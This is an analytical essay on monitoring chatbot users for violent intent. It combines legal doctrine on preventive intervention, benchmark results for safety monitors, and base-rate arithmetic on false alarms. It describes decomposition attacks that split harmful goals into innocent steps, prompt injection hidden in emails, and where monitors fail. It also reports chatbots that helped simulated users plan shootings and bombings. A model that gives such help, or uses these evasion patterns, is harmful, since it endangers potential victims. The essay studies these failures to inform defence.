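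The possibility that someone will change his mind is a strong argument against punishing him before he acts, but a weak one against merely stopping him, since nobody should let a gunman reach his victim just to give him another chance to back out. Some interventions also let the person reconsider. A chatbot that refuses to list a past gunman's weapons leaves the user free to change his mind, while a long detention largely makes the choice for him.

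One reply to all these arguments is that a firm intention is bad enough in itself. Someone who has resolved to kill a colleague, and who always does what he resolves to do, is surely at fault even if he has not left the house. Duff grants that such a person deserves censure, and Yaffe thinks a person can deserve some blame even after a change of heart. Yaffe discusses Arin Ahmed, a Palestinian who set out to commit a suicide bombing, got out of the car, saw mothers with their children and turned back. Under the Model Penal Code's defence of abandonment, which 26 American jurisdictions follow, a court would probably acquit her, but Yaffe would only reduce her sentence. He argues that a judge should look for the smallest penalty that would have given the offender sufficient reason not to go ahead, and Ahmed found sufficient reason without any penalty. But the judge would have other reasons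 to punish her, because she had still tried to kill people.

Ahmed had taken most of the steps toward a bombing, so her case does not show that an intention deserves punishment on its own. Intentions also look firmer in hindsight. Beforehand, an observer usually can't tell a man who will follow through from one who is talking himself into something he will never do. The reply is right that planning a murder is blameworthy, but blame alone does not justify punishment by the state. People blame one another for cruel wishes without wanting the police to search for those wishes, and a state that punished intentions alone would have to look into a great many private thoughts to find them.

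### Crimes that begin early

Legislatures have nonetheless made several kinds of early conduct criminal. In a conspiracy, the crime is the agreement. English law requires nothing more, while many American statutes also require an act to further the plan, though that act can be trivial. Rizzo and his three companions never found Rao, but their agreement to rob him could still be a conspiracy. An agreement is better evidence of intent than a private thought, and backing out of a group can be harder than dropping one's own plan. A user alone with a chatbot is not in a conspiracy, because the user has not agreed with anybody.

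Solicitation is the crime of asking someone else to commit a crime. Ronald Decker paid $5,000 to have his sister killed and told the supposed hitman, an undercover police officer, that he was completely sure. In California, he faced up to nine years for solicitation or life for attempted murder. The court treated the payment as enough for an attempt, but Yaffe thinks it had no real explanation for this. In his view, asking can be an attempt if the crime consists of causing a result, such as a death, because one person can cause a death through another, but not if the crime consists of an act that only the other person will perform.

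Possession offences apply to equipment and money. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, a person commits a crime by possessing money or other property that they intend to be used for terrorism, or that they have reasonable cause to suspect may be used for it. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 is broader, covering any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism if the person intends to commit one or help someone else do so. Zedner points out that the maximum sentence is life, and that buying a map or a railway timetable with that intent would be enough. Asking ChatGPT for the timetable with the same intent would presumably also be enough.

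Section 5 requires much less conduct than the substantial step test does, so a conviction depends almost entirely on intention. Prosecutors must prove that intention beyond reasonable doubt, and the suspect's messages may be their best evidence. The case for the offence is that if the police wait until a bomber is close to a crowd, a small mistake in timing could kill dozens of people. But an ordinary purchase can look sinister to a jury that has read something ugly on the buyer's phone. *Inchoate criminality*, a chapter in a handbook on ethics and criminal law, concludes that legislators should be cautious about any new offence but that blanket scepticism about offences that apply early is unwarranted. That seems fair for mass killing, though a life sentence for preparing a minor crime such as shoplifting would be absurd.

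Legislatures punish threats largely for the fear they cause, although threats can look like another early offence. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. She became so frightened that she cancelled performances. The Colorado courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state also had to show he was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. The Court did not require proof that he planned to hurt her.

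The Court added this requirement because people who fear being misunderstood may also avoid saying lawful things. The test doesn't fit chatbot users well, because someone who types a violent fantasy to ChatGPT may not expect any human to read it. If so, he has hardly disregarded a risk of frightening anyone. A monitor may still have good reason to treat his words as a warning sign, even if they are not a criminal threat.

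### Stopping people without convicting them

Police and courts can also intervene without proving a crime. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past the same shop window and peering in, about a dozen trips in all, and then confer with a third man. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped the three, patted down their outer clothing and found revolvers on two of them. An arrest requires probable cause, but the Supreme Court allowed a brief stop and pat-down on less, provided the officer could point to "specific and articulable facts" rather than a hunch. Lawyers call this standard reasonable suspicion. Justice Douglas dissented, objecting that the police now had more power to seize someone than a judge, who needs probable cause to issue a warrant.

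Civil commitment is much more severe. It allows a state to confine someone who is mentally ill and dangerous in a psychiatric hospital, even if he has committed no crime. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the balance of probabilities used in ordinary civil cases and proof beyond reasonable doubt. One of its reasons was that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. The uncomfortable result is that a person can lose his liberty on weaker proof partly because stronger proof is unavailable. A company could make the same excuse for relying on a monitor it knows to be inaccurate.

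### How many firearm removals avert one suicide?

Red flag laws in 21 US states and the District of Columbia allow civil courts to order the removal of guns from someone who seems likely to hurt himself or others. The police can request an order, as can relatives or doctors in some states. A judge can issue an emergency order without hearing from him, but a full hearing must follow within a week to a month, depending on the state. At that hearing, the state must typically show by clear and convincing evidence that he is dangerous. The order usually lasts no more than a year, and he can't buy guns during that time.

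Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, estimated how many deaths these orders prevent. They matched the records of 4,583 people subject to orders in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington with death records to identify who had died by suicide and how. They could not observe what these people would have done if they had kept their guns, so they estimated it in stages.

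The researchers first estimated how many suicide attempts lay behind each death. About 2% of intentional overdoses are fatal, so one overdose death implies roughly 50 attempts. Hanging is fatal in 53% of cases, so one death implies about two attempts. They then assumed that these people had kept their guns and used them in a certain share of the attempts, and that 90% of those attempts were fatal. They counted the extra deaths in this scenario as the deaths the orders averted.

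The answer depends on the share. The researchers' earlier estimate of 39%, based on gun ownership in different states, gives one suicide averted for every 17 orders. A newer estimate of 28%, based on handgun owners in California, gives one for every 23. Among the 2,850 people whose petitions mentioned a risk of suicide, the figures were 13 and 18 orders. Earlier studies of 762 people in Connecticut and 395 in Indiana used the same method and estimated 10 to 20 orders for each suicide averted.

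If these numbers are roughly right, most people who lose their guns under an order would not have killed themselves with a gun. The orders still look worthwhile because losing a gun for a year is much less serious than dying, but few people would accept locking up 17 people for a year to save one of them.

The numbers could be quite inaccurate, though. The calculation has no comparison group, and because it multiplies each overdose death by 50, a few such deaths can add hundreds of attempts to the estimate. *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders Needed* noted in 2024 that no earlier study had directly compared the suicide rate among people under orders with the rate in a comparable population. Studies of whole populations have produced mixed results. One in San Diego County found no significant effect on suicide or violent crime, but as Swanson and colleagues point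 out, courts there had issued only 355 orders over four years among 2.6 million people.

*Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared counties in four states that passed these laws with counties in eight that did not. It found 3.79 fewer firearm suicides per 100,000 people in the year after the laws passed. This is hard to believe because the average rate in the counties with the laws was only 2.1, so the laws would have had to prevent nearly two deaths for every one that occurred. Removal orders probably do save some suicidal people, but the evidence that they prevent violence against others, the danger that prompts OpenAI's referrals to the police, is much thinner.

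### Matching the response to the evidence

Stops and firearm orders suggest that weaker evidence can justify intervening if the response is milder and easier to reverse. To see why, let *p* be the probability that a person would do the harm, *B* the benefit of stopping someone who would, and *C* the burden of the same measure on someone who would not. Intervening does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

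If acting when right does 19 times as much good as acting when wrong does harm, a probability above 5% is enough to justify acting. The threshold for a criminal conviction is much higher. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

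American law follows the principle only roughly:

| Measure | Usual standard | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Street stop | Reasonable suspicion | A brief delay, sometimes a pat-down |
| Arrest | Probable cause | Custody while the case proceeds |
| Full firearm removal order | Clear and convincing evidence | No guns, usually for up to a year |
| Civil commitment | Clear and convincing evidence | Confinement in a hospital |
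| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Punishment and a criminal record |

Civil commitment is far harsher than a firearm order, yet it does not require stronger proof. The standards of proof also apply to different questions. A jury decides whether the defendant did something, while a judge hearing a firearm petition decides what somebody might do, which is harder to be sure about.

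The calculation is also dangerous, because if the feared harm is a massacre, *B* is so large that almost any measure seems justified at almost any probability. Courts resist this partly by limiting what each power allows. Reasonable suspicion permits only a short stop, however terrible the suspected crime. Courts also want facts about the individual, so belonging to a risky group should not be enough.

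OpenAI's possible responses, which range from answering more cautiously to making a referral, can be ranked by severity in the same way. But the company estimates *p*, *B* and *C* itself, and it has reason to underestimate *C* because wrongly suspected users bear most of it. Someone who loses his guns under a court order at least gets a hearing before a judge who did not request the order.

### When prevention punishes

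In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner warn that a measure the state calls preventive can in fact be a punishment. According to Carvalho's *Review of Preventive Justice* (2015), they accept that the state has a duty both to protect people and to respect individual rights, but fear that it usually puts protection first. They argue that if a preventive order is about as burdensome as a criminal penalty, the person should have the protections of a criminal trial before a court imposes it.

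Their examples include the anti-social behaviour order, which courts in England and Wales used until the mid-2010s. A court could forbid someone to do particular things, and breaking the order was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Parliament had abolished imprisonment for begging in 1982, but a beggar could still go to prison for breaking an order not to beg. In 2002 the House of Lords held that the proceedings for making an order were civil, which let courts admit hearsay, but it required the past behaviour to be proved to the criminal standard. So a preventive measure can keep some of the safeguards of a criminal trial even when the proceedings are civil.

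Carvalho mainly criticizes the book for trying to extend the principles of punishment to prevention without asking whether those principles have problems of their own. He has a point, since trials also convict innocent people. But that hardly justifies giving people less protection when the state restricts them for what they might do.

In 2014, Birmingham's city council doubted that it could secure convictions against a group of men over their dealings with a vulnerable 17-year-old girl. Instead, it obtained civil injunctions, on the balance of probabilities, that barred them from approaching girls under 18 in public. One man was willing to accept the restriction but fought it once the judge said he would name him publicly, apparently because he minded the label more than the restriction. A user who gets a vaguer answer from ChatGPT isn't labelled in anyone else's eyes, but a teenager is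 if his parents learn that OpenAI banned him over violence, and so is a man whose name the company gives to the police.

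## How well can a monitor infer intent from words and behaviour?

Monitors do fairly well when the harm is plain in what a user writes or an agent does. They do worse when they must infer a purpose from a series of ordinary-looking steps. Researchers have tested them mostly on invented users with scripted purposes.

### From one message to many chats

The simplest monitor reads one message at a time. It prompts a language model to score how suspicious the message looks, and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. It can catch a user who asks outright for help with a shooting, but it can infer little about intent from a lone question about how a past gunman got his weapons.

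A monitor that reads a whole conversation repeats this step as each message arrives, taking all the earlier messages into account. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe such monitors by the input they receive, how often they give a score and what they score. In their tests, a model typically wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and for most models the researchers averaged five runs. The alarm was raised at the first message whose score reached a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones.

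OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT connect separate conversations. These are short factual notes about earlier chats that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, so far suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Suppose a user writes on Monday that he wants the staff at his old school dead, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask about a gunman. With a note from Monday, ChatGPT can treat the question more cautiously, perhaps by leaving out details or trying to calm him down.

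OpenAI says its updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 16% in cases of harm to others and by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI built these internal tests from hard cases, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. It also left out the starting rates, so a 52% improvement could mean going from 20% safe responses to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%.

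OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This is reassuring for most people, but less so for the few whose notes are wrong. If a note records a character's plan as the novelist's own, ChatGPT may treat her next question as suspicious without seeing the original chapter.

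### Harmless steps and harmful sequences

A user can split a harmful request into parts that each look innocent, which researchers call a decomposition attack. For example, a novice might build ransomware by asking for help with one bug at a time. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) gave three language models the same harmful goals, first as a single request and then as a conversation planned in about four steps. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful help in 10% of cases when given the whole goal at once and 86% when given it in stages. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from zero to 14%.

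The trick works because people planning harm do many of the same things as everyone else. For the same reason, a monitor that has learned to flag the sequence will also flag some innocent people. A university department that publishes its criteria for PhD applicants, changes how much each criterion counts and discusses which applicants suit which professors might be running a fair competition, or arranging places for candidates whom certain professors have already chosen.

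That example comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test by researchers at King's College London and elsewhere. They had GPT-5-mini write pairs of action sequences for the same task, one honest and one with a hidden unethical objective. The 1,000 sequences cover academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life, and each has five to ten steps. The researchers cut the unethical ones just before the first openly unethical step and asked monitors whether each would end badly.

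They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged sequences that are unethical) and recall (the share of unethical sequences that are flagged). When half the sequences are unethical, a monitor that flags every sequence scores 0.667, so 0.667 is a better baseline than zero.

| Judge | F1 just before the unethical step |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
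| GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the sequences | 0.852 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| A simple classifier reading the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175 to 0.261 |

The Qwen3Guard models, which are trained as safety filters, presumably did so badly because they look for explicit harm, which the researchers had removed. GPT-5.4 did much better but still missed 31% of the unethical sequences. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

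The human score is inflated because the researchers dropped annotators who scored below 0.3. Those who remained agreed only moderately, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers partly attribute this to real ethical ambiguity, which seems right.

Letting a model reason before it answered usually lowered its score. One of the larger Qwen3 models fell from 0.796 to 0.588. In most of the cases the Qwen3 models missed, they had either accepted steps because those steps followed a formal procedure or judged each step without considering the pattern. But reasoning did bring their estimates of likelihood closer to people's. Most models tended to give estimates near the ends of the scale, while people used the whole range. Such extreme estimates are a drawback if a company wants to match its response to the probability of harm.

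Monitors also performed worse with partial evidence in *HINTBench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents. The best monitor had an average F1 of 80 out of 100 when it could read an agent's whole record, but only 64 when the record stopped after the first risky action. It therefore missed many cases even though the first risky action was in the record.

### Alarms during preparation

A monitor can correctly infer a harmful purpose and still act at the wrong time. To test for this, Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into parts. Others involve prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

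The first measure was AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful record above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On split requests, a monitor that read the whole conversation reached 0.96. One that saw only the agent's latest message still reached 0.90, probably because the agent's own actions eventually look harmful. When the monitors could flag at most 10% of harmless records, the one that read the whole conversation caught 96% of harmful records, and the one that saw only the latest message caught 78%.

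The researchers then asked when the alarm came. They defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one record, the agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 25 should count as a success, while one at message 1 would be much too early and one at message 71 would be too late.

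By this measure, the monitor that read everything succeeded on only 17% of the split requests, and the best monitor succeeded on 50%. Nearly all the failures were early alarms. The researchers inspected a sample and found that many alarms came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one of the 21 cases, nothing harmful had been said or done yet.

In legal terms, these monitors often treated preparation as an attempt. But many of the early alarms correctly predicted where the conversation was going, and some came just one message before the window opened. Allowing four extra messages raised the success rates of the monitors compared by 14 to 27 percentage points. An early alarm could still justify a more careful answer, but it would hardly justify a ban.

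Pramod and colleagues also tested refusals. They copied records of harmful behaviour up to the point where the agent was about to do harm, then had it refuse instead. With most models, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count those alarms as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. A company worried about the user might call them correct, since the user made the same request in both versions.

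In a prompt injection attack, the user is innocent and the harmful words come from someone else. The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation did little better than guessing on these attacks, with an AUC of 0.52, and no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63%. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's current action instead, its AUC rose to 0.985, and it did almost as well as before on split requests. This is a strong argument for judging an agent's actions, but that approach doesn't help much when a user only asks questions.

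One model wrote all the new material in these records, and other models marked where the harm began. When two models marked the same 40 records, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The researchers also warn that good results on these records do not show that a monitor could withstand deliberate attempts to evade it.

### Asking before refusing

A monitor that is unsure of someone's purpose could have the chatbot ask. A novelist who has asked about the gunman could explain her book in a few seconds. Guo and colleagues built TrajSafe, a small language model that reads each new message before the chatbot replies. It can let the chatbot answer normally, or privately instruct it to ask about the user's intent, limit the answer, steer towards a harmless goal or refuse.

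The monitor TrajSafe was trained on simulated users, each with a benign or malicious goal that it could not see. It was rewarded for keeping the conversation harmless and for intervening sparingly. It earned full marks for restraint if it intervened once or twice with a malicious user, but lost marks for any intervention with a benign one.

They tested it on 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios. The results for Llama-3.1-8B compare it with two existing filters that screened the user's messages, and with an untrained model that also chose when and how to intervene:

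| Monitor | Conversations with harmful help to malicious users | Conversations with needless refusals to benign users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52% | 34% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard | 30% | 55% |
| Untrained monitor | 55% | 34% |
| TrajSafe | 10% | 12% |

TrajSafe prevented more harm than either filter and refused few benign users, while the more protective filter needlessly refused more than half of them. On malicious tasks from a separate source, TrajSafe cut harmful help from 73% to 15%, so what it had learned applied beyond its training scenarios. It still misread some situations, such as when it mistook a medical exam question in a general knowledge test for a real consultation and had the chatbot recommend a specialist.

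These results combine every kind of intervention, so it is unclear how much the questions helped. Training also discouraged TrajSafe from asking questions when they are most useful, which is when the user might be innocent, because it penalised every question put to an innocent user. And a person planning a shooting can say that he is writing a novel. The answer might give the monitor more evidence, but it may mostly help to tell honest people from bad liars.

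### Predicting what comes next

*AERIC* (2026) tries to detect harm before it appears in the chatbot's reply. It reads hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). From these it calculates three scores. The first, *f*, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The second, *c*, measures signs that the reply is still safe or supportive. The third, *r*, measures how far the reply has drifted in an unsafe direction, which AERIC learned by comparing safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. It combines them as

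*g* = *f* − α*c* + β*r*

where α and β are weights. AERIC then smooths the result by adding 30% of the new score to 70% of the previous running value, so that one odd word is less likely to set it off. If the running value reaches a threshold, it raises an alarm.

On two collections of subtly harmful dialogue and advice, AERIC reached AUCs of 0.71 and 0.86 with the model Qwen3-8B. The strongest alternative, which also filters replies as the model writes them, reached 0.68 and 0.82. These differences are small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. AERIC has a clearer advantage in speed, adding about 2% to the time a reply takes, while the alternative adds 79%.

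In a further test, AERIC raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens for 64% of openly harmful requests, compared with 11% for the rival. The researchers had tuned AERIC's threshold to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe examples but left the rival on its own settings, so the comparison favours AERIC.

AERIC predicts what the chatbot will say, not what the user intends. If the chatbot safely refuses a dangerous user, AERIC may have nothing to detect, while a careless answer to a novelist could trigger an alarm. That makes it better suited to stopping a reply than to judging a person. Its developers leave open what should follow an alarm, such as ending the reply, asking a question or calling in a human reviewer.

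Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* that predictions about agents also become less reliable further ahead. They gave agents forecasts of what their next action might lead to, and in one version blocked any action with a bad forecast. On digital office tasks, blocking raised the safety score of an agent running GPT-5.6 Terra from 72.5 to 78.3 but lowered its task completion score from 89.8 to 85.2. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the forecasts. An agent may behave more cautiously just because it has received a warning, so a safer outcome is weak evidence that the monitor's prediction was correct.

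### When users announced violent intent

Intent should be easiest to infer when users make it obvious. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested how ten popular chatbots responded to such users. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. They simulated planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings across 18 scenarios and collected more than 700 responses, IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported. Their messages also included clues to a violent motive, such as racist remarks or slang from misogynist forums, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

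One of the boys asked Meta AI about a misogynist killer, called women manipulative and asked how to punish them. He then asked for a map of a particular high school and where to buy a gun nearby. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that Meta AI suggested shops and two shooting ranges. Asking for a gun shop is ordinary enough in the United States, but he had already given a motive in his earlier messages.

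On average, the chatbots in one study gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped every time, Meta AI 97% of the time and ChatGPT 61% of the time. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses and was the only chatbot to do so reliably.

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to better detect and refuse violent requests. Google said the test had used an older version of Gemini. Gizmodo thought the findings seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour. These are fair reasons not to treat 61% as ChatGPT's current rate, but they do not justify dismissing a gun shop recommendation to a supposed 13-year-old who had just asked how to make women pay.

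The published results are also a limited guide to monitoring because they concern users with violent intent. They can't show whether Claude distinguished these users from innocent ones or was just stricter with everybody. And they cover only the chatbots' replies, so they would be the same whether or not a company's reviewers flagged an account afterwards.

Later tests suggest that the problem persists. In May 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, posed as ordinary users to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four helped them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid, according to Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026). Claude did so even though it had been cautious with openly violent boys. This took the investigators less than half a day, as Raw Story's *Chatbots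 tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reported. In October, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that three in five AI models failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

### Invented users and real ones

The CCDH test measures whether chatbots respond to signs of violent intent, which people can show without having the intent. Nobody in the test was going to hurt anyone, so a monitor that flagged every one of the supposed boys would have passed while being wrong about the people actually typing. That is reasonable in a safety test, because a chatbot should not help someone who appears to be planning a massacre.

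The simulated users in PreAct-Bench and TrajSafe have the same limitation, because the experimenters assigned their purposes. Guo and colleagues trained a model to play malicious users in TrajSafe's training because ordinary models might drop the role or refuse the goal. Real people drop their goals too, and someone who asks about a gunman while in a rage after losing his job may have no settled intention for a monitor to discover. Others are joking or writing fiction.

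Real users' intent may also be easier to infer than that of invented users in some respects. Real users ramble, repeat themselves and mention their jobs and families, which gives a monitor more context than a four-step plan. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that its synthetic sequences could make the task look either harder or easier than it is. *HINTBench* includes 60 records reconstructed from real-world cases, on which the best monitors scored about 78 out of 100, but it describes the set as too small to rank monitors reliably.

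None of these studies links a monitor's judgement to what a person later did. Some individual cases do, and the best known is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI staff had flagged the attacker's account months earlier, according to the CCDH summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, and the company had banned it. The case is evidence that a flag can pick out a dangerous person, but it doesn't show how often flags do so, because flagged users who hurt nobody do not make the news.

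Because attacks are so rare, a proper study would have to follow many flagged users and a comparable group of unflagged ones. It could perhaps match accounts with court records, much as Swanson and colleagues matched firearm orders with death records. Interventions would make the results hard to interpret. If the police visit a flagged man and he never attacks anyone, the monitor may have been wrong, the visit may have stopped him, or he may have changed his mind on his own. The clearest evidence would come from flags a company decided not to act on, but the company would have to keep track of people it had already cleared.

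## How many innocent people are flagged when real threats are rare?

Even a very accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if the harm it looks for is rare enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has one billion users and one in a million, or 1,000 people, are planning violence. The monitor flags 99% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else.

The monitor therefore flags 990 planners and misses ten. It also flags 0.1% of the remaining users, about a million people who were planning nothing. Its precision is therefore only about 0.1%, meaning that roughly one in every thousand people it flags is a planner.

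Human review can greatly reduce the number of innocent people flagged. If reviewers keep 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, 891 planners and about 10,000 innocent users remain flagged, and precision rises to about 8%. The reviewers also dismiss 99 planners, in addition to the 10 the monitor missed, so the whole process misses 109 of the 1,000. At ten minutes a case, reviewing a million alarms would take about a hundred people a year, which a large AI company could afford.

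The most optimistic assumption here may be that reviewers uphold only 1% of false alarms. The false alarms they see, such as a novelist's detailed plot or a furious message from someone who doesn't mean it, already looked enough like threats for the monitor to flag them. If reviewers uphold 10% instead, fewer than 1% of the flags that remain after review will be real threats.

### Changing the numbers

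The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds that a random user is a planner times the ratio of the catch rate to the false positive rate. In the example, the starting odds are one to a million and the ratio is 990. Review multiplies the odds by another 90, because reviewers are 90 times as likely to keep a correct alarm as a false one.

| Change to the example | Precision before review | Precision after review |
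|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 8% |
| Ten times as many planners | 1% | 47% |
| A tenth as many planners | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 1% | 47% |
| Monitor catches every planner | 0.1% | 8% |
| Monitor catches half the planners | 0.05% | 4% |

The base rate and the false positive rate matter about equally, since a tenfold change in either changes the odds that a flagged user is a real threat tenfold. Improving the catch rate from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference to the share of flagged users who are real threats. A company can do little to change how many of its users are planning violence, so it has to reduce false positives. It could also watch a narrower group with a higher base rate, such as users who have named a target, but it would then miss anyone outside that group who is planning violence.

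The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested did well when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless records, a hundred times the false positive rate in the example. At that rate, a billion users would produce 100 million false alarms, and only about one alarm in 100,000 would be correct. Real users mostly ask about things like homework and cooking, so the false positive rate in practice is surely much lower. Still, a test in which half the cases are harmful, like *PreAct-Bench*, gives little idea of how often a monitor's alarms would be correct in real use.

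The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether the error rate is per user or per conversation. If errors are independent, someone who has 1,000 conversations a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm that year. But the errors probably aren't independent. A crime writer may set off the monitor every week while most people never do, so a small group of innocent users would receive most of the false alarms.

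### When an alarm justifies acting

As with firearm removal orders, stopping someone is worthwhile on average when the probability of harm, *p*, is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applied the same rule to patients who may or may not have a disease, and doctors have used it since.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it from four possible outcomes. For a monitor, let *U*₁ be the value of intervening with someone who would do harm and *U*₂ the value of intervening with someone who would not. Let *U*₃ and *U*₄ be the values of leaving those same two people alone. Intervening is better on average when

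*pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂ > *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄

The benefit *B* is *U*₁ − *U*₃, and the cost *C* is *U*₄ − *U*₂. Rearranging gives *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, and so *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Because *B* is a difference, it includes only harm that would otherwise have happened. Stopping a planner who was about to give up anyway prevents no attack. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. If *p* is the probability that a user is planning an attack, *B* has to allow for planners who would never go through with it, but if *p* is the probability that he would carry it out, *p* already accounts for them.

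Suppose a needlessly vague answer causes an innocent user one unit of annoyance, and an attack is as bad as ten million units. Suppose a cautious answer also prevents one attack for every 1,000 planners who receive it, because most of the others find the information elsewhere or never act. Then *B* is 10,000, *C* is 1 and the threshold is about 0.01%. An alarm that is correct 0.1% of the time is well above this, so the chatbot can answer cautiously without waiting for a human reviewer. But giving every user cautious answers would do more harm than good, because only one user in a million (0.0001%) is a planner.

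A police visit is much worse for an innocent person, who may be frightened or humiliated in front of the neighbours. If that harm counts as 10,000 units and visits stop one planner in ten from attacking, a visit is justified when the chance that the person is planning an attack is above about 1%. The monitor's alarm alone doesn't meet that threshold, but an alarm upheld by human review does, at 8%. If visits stop only one planner in a hundred, the threshold rises to about 9%, and even the reviewed alarm falls short. The case for a visit therefore depends heavily on how often visits prevent attacks, and both rates used here are guesses.

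Pauker and Kassirer used two thresholds, because a doctor can also order a test before deciding on treatment. For a monitor, the test is human review. Suppose having a stranger read the user's chats does 100 units of harm, and a police visit prevents an attack by one planner in ten. Review before a visit is then worthwhile when *p* is between about 0.02% and 9%. Above 9%, sending the police at once comes out better in this calculation, because reviewers would wrongly dismiss a tenth of the planners. That seems wrong for something as serious as a police visit, and the calculation leaves out any right to have a person check the evidence first.

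The thresholds also depend on whose values go into them. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than the disease it prevents. Doubling that weight doubles the threshold. Someone the police have visited over a short story would probably give *C* a much higher weight than the company that sent them would.

### Software that watches students

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. The Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) found that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework.

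So more than a third of the alerts were of some concern, which is far better than 0.1%. This is probably because Gaggle looks for signs of self-harm as well as violence, and unhappy teenagers are much more common than school shooters. Human reviewers had also already seen the alerts. Gaggle says trained staff remove false positives before a school hears about them, according to the AI Incident Database, although a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do this work. An alert could be of some concern without involving a threat, so the share that correctly identified someone in danger could be much lower than a third.

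Alerts can also affect a large share of students. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one district within a year, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, about one in four students had an alert. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

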